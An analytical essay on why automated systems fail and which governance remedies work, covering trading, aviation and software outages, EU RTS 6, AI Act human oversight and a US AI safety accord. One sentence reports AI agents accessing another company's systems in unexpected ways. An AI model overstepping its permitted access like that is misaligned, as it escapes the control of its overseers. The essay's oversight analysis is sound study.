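If lacking an owner doubled the risk, reviewers would find a missing owner in about 82% of accidents (1,400 ÷ 1,700). That would be about eleven cases in a sample of thirteen, compared with about nine if lacking an owner had no effect. Thirteen accidents are too few to distinguish reliably between these two possibilities, even with complete information about ownership.

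Some evidence suggests that weak governance is common among firms that have had no disaster. When the FCA reviewed a sample of trading firms in 2025, some had not clearly defined who owned their controls. The chemical industry offers a roughly similar example. According to Perrow, the US government found that American plants had 17 releases in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential as Bhopal, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were absent each time.

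Case selection weakens claims about how often badly governed systems fail, but it has much less effect on claims about a particular accident. For example, Knight's loss would have been far smaller with a working position limit, and that calculation does not depend on what happened at other firms.

### Comparisons inside the cases

Some cases also contain their own comparison, which is the best reply to these objections. Each supports a different conclusion.

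Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on whole baskets for nine years while its London desk had none, so the control was known, affordable and possible in the same trading system. There is no public record of a New York trader making the same mistake, so the comparison doesn't show that the block reduced accidents there. On the day of the error, the London trader sent all 349 stock orders in the basket at the same moment. London's system blocked 58 of them, mainly because they exceeded its limits, and let 291 through. This is strong evidence that hard blocks stop what they cover, but it doesn't explain why Citigroup failed to cover the basket as a whole.

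Seven of Knight's eight servers had the new code and worked until technicians put the old code back, and then they failed like the eighth. This is almost an experiment, and it leaves little doubt that a software defect caused the failure. It does not show that governance was a cause, because all eight servers had the same management, the same missing procedures and the same disconnected limit. Nobody checked the technician's work on the seven servers either, yet the new code was installed correctly on them.

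The warnings in the Two Sigma memoranda show that the danger was foreseeable, but not that any particular remedy would have worked. The first remedy, restricting access, did not stop the changes.

Comparing incidents within the same firm over time may be more useful than any of these. Leveson quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's argument that when an organisation has drifted close to the edge of safety, removing one trigger only delays the accident until another sets it off. If he is right, the same gap should allow different faults to cause losses. At Knight, test data caused a loss in 2011 and old code caused a much larger one in 2012, and the firm had no adequate automatic stop either time. At Two Sigma, an employee overwrote parameters by accident while another was changing them on purpose. Each firm had the same weakness through two incidents with different triggers, as one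 would expect if the weakness mattered more than the trigger. Two incidents per firm are too few to establish a rate, though, and reviewers search a firm's history for earlier incidents only after a large one.

The comparisons support the claim that missing controls let particular faults or mistakes cause much more harm than they otherwise would have. They do not show that a measure such as naming an owner makes a firm's systems fail less often.

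### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson rejects the choice between technical and organisational causes. Her model treats safety as a control problem. Engineers and managers set constraints, which are conditions the system must always meet, and an accident happens when nothing enforces them adequately. For example, a valve, a program, an operator and a maintenance budget might all help enforce a maximum pressure in a tank.

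A chemical accident in England shows why she thinks a search for broken parts is too narrow. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every setting as it was. One day it detected low oil in a gearbox and followed that rule. The catalyst had just gone in and the cooling water was only beginning to increase, so the computer held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air, although no component had failed.

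*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) sorts causes into three levels. The lowest covers the events themselves, the middle covers the conditions that directly produced them, such as a design flaw, and the highest covers systemic factors, such as weak management of change. Systemic factors apply to the widest range of accidents, so correcting them should prevent the most harm.

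In Knight's case, the constraint would be that unwanted positions must stay below a set limit. SMARS had lost its count of shares, the account's limit was not connected to trading, and compliance staff checked only whether existing controls worked. Because programmers, managers and compliance staff all failed to enforce the same constraint, asking whether the accident was "really" technical adds nothing.

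Human and software errors are also similar in Leveson's model, because any controller acts on a picture of the system's current state, and accidents can follow when that picture is wrong. The Citigroup trader saw −58,000,000 on a screen. Amazon's program relied on a check that had gone out of date, and Grigorev's deletion tool used an old list. Boeing's chief project engineer approved a function without knowing how many sensors it used.

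This breadth is also a weakness, because almost any accident can count as inadequate control. Under this model, the cases could hardly have shown that governance did not matter. Investigators can use the model to ask better questions, but not to determine which failure contributed most. Leveson also holds that most software-related losses come from programs that do what their developers intended. MCAS did, but Knight, NATS, CrowdStrike, Amazon's cloud outage and Microsoft's outage all involved code that did something its developers did not intend. Leveson acknowledges that scientific comparisons of her methods with older ones are only beginning.

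### The trader, the technicians and the pilots

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced its title term for an operator who had limited control but takes the blame. This protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Passi and Singh later applied the term to users of AI agents.

One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the gauge the operators relied on was misleading. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that the attention they received hid the designers and managers who had shaped their choices.

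Elish's idea of moral crumple zones concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She expects these zones to form mainly right after a well-publicised accident, before a full investigation. In one exception, the press blamed the computer rather than the operators when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

The Citigroup trader is a partial match. Citigroup blamed an individual error, although a failed data feed had misled the trader. But the trader had considerable control over the order, and the regulators fined Citigroup's companies and treated the error as only the start of the problem.

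Knight's technician does not fit this pattern, because the SEC mentioned the missed server but focused on the lack of a second check, and Knight's chief executive blamed the firm's infrastructure. The technician at El Dorado, Arkansas, may fit better. Less than three weeks after the ground stop, the head of the FAA told Congress that this person had forced a change through. Elish describes a similar sequence after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Within days, a police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Two months later, the NTSB reported that the car's software had misidentified the pedestrian and that its automatic braking was off. In the El Dorado case, which is recent and still disputed, it is too early to tell whether the technician was careless or had poor instructions.

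The case of the MAX pilots best fits the view that governance was the cause, although most reviewers considered the design the main cause. Boeing and the FAA relied on pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS within seconds, but the pilots' manual did not mention the system. Elish found a similar arrangement in the certification of autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot's error is recognised as a fault.

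## What the reviews recommend and whether it works

The reviews differ on causes but recommend largely the same remedies. Most fall into seven categories, and for each category at least one of the thirteen cases shows how an organisation can have such a remedy on paper and get little protection from it.

| Remedy | Reviews that asked for it or found it missing | How it failed in practice |
|---|---|---|
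| Named owner | Civil Aviation Authority's panel on NATS | Boeing's chief project engineer answered for MCAS but did not know it used one sensor |
| Authority to stop | SEC on Knight | MAX pilots had cutout switches but had never heard of MCAS |
| Automatic limits | SEC on Knight, FCA and PRA on Citigroup, Amazon on its cloud outage | Knight had a $2 million limit with no connection to its order software |
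| Second check on changes | SEC on Knight, Amazon after the Cost Explorer interruption | Two Sigma's engineers carried out every ticket without judging it |
| Staged rollout | CrowdStrike's root cause analysis | Microsoft staged its gateway update, but the defect appeared only under later loads |
| Alerts that reach someone able to act | SEC on Knight, FCA and PRA on Citigroup | Citigroup's covering desk received 284 alerts and did not escalate them |
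| Rehearsed recovery | Civil Aviation Authority's panel on NATS | Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time, never as a chain |

### What European law requires of trading firms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as regulatory technical standard 6 (RTS 6), has legally required trading firms in Europe to adopt most of these measures since January 2018. Britain kept it as law after leaving the EU. In June 2018 the PRA (2018) added a statement of what it expects from the firms it supervises. Both texts were in force well before May 2022, when Citigroup's trader typed 58 million into the wrong field.

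**Owners.** RTS 6 calls for "clear lines of accountability", and the PRA explains what that involves. Before a firm approves an algorithm, it should assign owners who answer for its use and performance. Risk controls and emergency stops also need owners, and the firm must name a senior manager responsible for all algorithmic trading. The firm should also keep a single inventory of its controls that records each control's current setting, who may change it and who receives its alerts. A reviewer who compared the entries could see that one desk has a limit another lacks, as Citigroup's London desk did.

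Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses, a capability called "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel selectively. Cancelling orders would probably not have saved Knight, because SMARS kept sending new ones and the exchanges quickly filled many of them. A separate article addresses that problem by requiring firms to have a way to shut down the algorithm or the whole system without disrupting the market.

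The PRA expects firms to test how quickly their emergency stops work, a useful addition because Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel. It also expects the written procedure to name who may restart trading. Neither text explicitly allows staff to stop a system without asking permission, so a firm could comply with both and still make a technician wait for a manager's approval. ESMA is more explicit about outside suppliers. It says a firm that outsources its algorithms should be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had no comparable power over pattern files.

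Article 15 requires hard limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a counter that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns the strategy back on. The market access rule that Knight broke in the United States has some similar requirements.

A firm sets its own limits, so it can satisfy the article's wording with limits that catch very little. ESMA therefore expects firms to justify the settings with data and to record how often each limit is triggered. It also expects them to apply limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent. This last check directly addresses Knight's fault, because SMARS had lost count of the shares it had bought.

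**Changes.** A person chosen by senior management must review every material change to a live trading system beforehand, and the firm must record who made the change, who approved it and when. Two Sigma's tickets would have supplied much of that record but not the review. The PRA wants people who did not write the code to test it, and the firm to document any important differences between the test system and the live one. Microsoft's load tests on older, less powerful servers show why such differences matter.

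The PRA warns firms against dividing a large change into small ones that receive lighter checks, and ESMA warns that a series of minor recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody tests. Under RTS 6, a firm must also set limits on a new algorithm's orders, positions and markets before it goes live, which is a form of staged rollout.

**Alerts and rehearsal.** Software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time. The firm must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. Slow alerts were not the problem at Citigroup, where the software produced its 284 alerts within six seconds.

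Under RTS 6, firms must test their arrangements for disruptions, including the loss of staff or suppliers, every year. They must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Doubling is a sensible minimum for a busy day but a weak test of a cascade, in which the remaining servers take on the load of those that failed. In Microsoft's outage, which RTS 6 does not cover, the load on each remaining server could have risen about fivefold.

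### The annual self-assessment

Article 9 of RTS 6 requires firms to check their own compliance once a year. The risk management function writes a validation report on the firm's algorithms, governance and emergency arrangements. If the firm has internal auditors, they examine the report. Senior management approves it, and the firm must correct the deficiencies the report identifies.

Knight's annual review had a similar purpose, and its compliance staff mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended. The European Commission's version is harder to limit to such confirmation, because it lists controls the firm must look for and requires a function separate from the traders to write the review. But the assessors are still employees judging their own firm. The rule does not require an outside auditor, although some firms use one.

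### Human oversight under Article 14

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to keep in mind automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

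No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments already in force by the end of July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same years in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. When the Commission proposed the change, the law firm Kennedys listed human oversight among the affected duties in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

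Even if the article had been in force, it would have changed few of the thirteen cases. Most involved ordinary software, whereas Annex III lists particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. ESMA points out that AI trading is not on the list, though the list is reviewed annually. A coding agent with access to a customer's database would probably fall outside it too.

### The American accord

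In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

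- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI's agents had accessed Hugging Face's systems in this way in July.

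These commitments deal with ownership and monitoring more than with authority. A team that monitors safety can report a problem but still have no authority to stop the model that caused it. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. A company that can replace its auditor at will is likely to receive gentler reports. The SEC's terms for Knight's consultant offer a standard for judging the auditors' independence, because Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval.

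### Ten trading firms in 2025

The FCA's review of algorithmic trading controls is the best available check on whether firms follow RTS 6. It covered ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, then requested data and met the firms to examine particular areas more closely.

All ten firms had adequate automatic limits on orders. Many applied them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Firms introduced new algorithms gradually, sometimes starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018.

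The weaknesses were mostly organisational. Besides the unclear ownership of controls, the FCA found lists of algorithms that did not name who was approved to operate them, out-of-date policies, and compliance staff who knew too little to challenge the traders. Some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6. Others identified deficiencies that the firms were slow to correct, which is closer to what happened at Two Sigma. The FCA required two of the firms to give attestations, which are formal promises to improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

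The pattern is encouraging, because the control that would have done most to contain the losses at Knight and Citigroup was the one that every firm had. But the sample was only ten firms, and the FCA did not say it chose them at random. Even if a quarter of all such firms had inadequate limits, a random sample of ten would include none of them about once in 18 times. The FCA also assessed whether the limits were adequate under the rules. Citigroup had many hard blocks in 2022, and a reviewer could have been impressed by them without noticing that one was missing.

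ESMA judged the controls at EU firms less favourably, but the two findings are compatible because ESMA covered a wider range of firms, while the FCA looked only at specialists whose whole business is trading by computer.

### Whether the remedies reduce incidents

Neither review compared the number of incidents before and after RTS 6. Such a comparison would be difficult even with good records. Suppose Europe had one serious trading failure every two years, and the rule halved the rate. Over eight years the expected number would fall from four to two, and chance could easily produce that difference. Trading also changed in other ways during the same period. The counts of triggered limits that ESMA now asks firms to collect could eventually provide better evidence, because small events are common enough to measure. A rising count could still mean either more mistakes or stricter limits.

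Surgical checklists, a simple second check, have been studied by comparing deaths before and after their introduction. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) covered eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8% of 3,955 after. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had required hospitals to report their checklist use. Across more than 200,000 operations, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, although the hospitals reported very high compliance.

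The Ontario patients started at lower risk, and neither study had a control group, so the difference in results has several possible explanations. One is that teams in the first study had volunteered and received help in changing how they worked, while many in Ontario simply ticked the boxes. Two Sigma's tickets suggest that a second check on software can also become a formality.

Aviation at least tracks whether anyone acts on a recommendation. Under the U.S. Code, the transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to each NTSB recommendation addressed to the department and state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The NTSB then judges the reply and can keep the recommendation open for years. But this record measures compliance, and a recipient can carry out a recommendation that makes no difference to safety.

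Follow-up on most of the other cases is weaker. The PRA had an outside expert check Citigroup's corrections, but Knight's consultant reported privately. The recommendations to NATS are worded so loosely that they would be nearly impossible to audit.

### People as emergency stops

Several of the remedies rely on a person noticing a problem and intervening in time. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why this often fails. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. These usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

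Bainbridge gave two reasons to expect trouble. First, experiments on attention show that people can watch closely for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Second, skills fade without use. An operator who has spent years watching a machine do the work may be out of practice when it fails, and conditions are likely to be unusually difficult at that point. Both problems get worse as automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

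The 737 MAX fits this account, and so does Citigroup's trader, who had learned from hundreds of harmless warnings that pop-up boxes did not matter. NATS's engineers kept their general skills but had never dealt with this fault, which had not occurred in the 15 million plans the processor had already handled.

Ben Green took the objection further in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a doubtful algorithm look acceptable and shifts blame from those who chose it to the person supervising it, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, and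 provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to approve it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) supports part of this argument. In the experiment, 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%. Expertise helped considerably, but even experts followed bad advice on scans they would probably have judged correctly alone.

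Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI. This matters for oversight because a supervisor who knows the task better than the system has something to contribute. However, the experiments mostly tested ordinary decisions, not emergencies in which someone must decide whether to shut down a live system.

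Human intervention also worked in several of the thirteen cases. Citigroup's trader found the error by checking an unrelated record, and a third pilot in the cockpit saved the Lion Air flight to Jakarta. Both had information that the people or systems already dealing with the problem had missed. But in each case the right person looked largely by luck, and no procedure should depend on that.

### Let the machine stop and the person restart

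Automatic limits remove much of the difficulty by changing what people have to do. Under the repeated-execution rule in RTS 6, software stops the strategy and a designated person decides whether to turn it back on. That person does not have to stay alert for hours or react within seconds, and can consult colleagues before deciding. Railway's two-day delay on deletions works similarly.

This arrangement works only if stopping is safe. A broker can stop trading at some cost, but an aircraft in flight cannot switch everything off, and NATS's system stopped automatically but took six hours to restart. The person in charge of restarting can also repeat the original mistake. Knight's technicians put faulty code back on seven working servers, and Citigroup's trader clicked through a final confirmation.

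Rehearsal addresses fading skills, but Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can practise for a fault that nobody has imagined. Training therefore has to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. A trading firm might teach staff to disconnect any system whose position is growing if they cannot explain the growth within two minutes. Technicians could practise that without knowing about Power Peg. The PRA moves in this direction by asking firms to write down in advance what they would consider when deciding whether to stop.

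Limits and rehearsals do not address Green's second point, because a company can install limits, rehearse every quarter and still use automation where it should not. Limits also do little when the harm comes from many small decisions that are each within bounds. For example, Two Sigma's altered models probably never sent an order that a size limit would have rejected.

### Delay, needless halts and paperwork

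Organisations pay for these controls whether or not an accident would have happened without them. NATS estimated that keeping specialists on site at all times would cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year, while the 2023 failure cost between £75 million and £100 million. On those figures, the extra staff would be worth their cost only if they prevented one such failure every four to nine years, which supports the panel's preference for extra cover only at busy periods.

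Checks also slow down repairs. If a second reviewer takes a day to approve a fix, the fault remains for that day, and CrowdStrike's customers could be exposed to a new attack while a file passed through its stages. RTS 6 allows for this by making the depth of a review proportionate to the size of the change. This is sensible, but someone has to judge the size first, and Knight's reuse of an old flag would probably have looked like a small change.

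Hard blocks sometimes stop correct orders. The European Commission's standard lets a firm release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. If a firm sends a million orders a day and wrongly blocks one in 100,000, staff must deal with ten a day, which takes two and a half hours at 15 minutes each. The delay may cost the firm more than the staff time. Citigroup's trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares as a hedge. If a block had delayed the correct order while prices fell 1%, the missing hedge would have cost about $580,000.

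Firms that suffer such delays have reason to loosen the limits. Citigroup tripled its price-movement threshold when markets became volatile in 2020, which was defensible at the time, but then left it there for two years. Giving temporary changes an expiry date would be a simple safeguard.

Paperwork is the hardest burden to judge, because a firm's documents can understate or overstate its controls. The FCA found firms that were testing their algorithms without a formal written procedure, so an auditor who read only the documents would have marked them down for lacking tests they were in fact running. Knight's reviewers, by contrast, were correcting documents while SMARS had no working limit.
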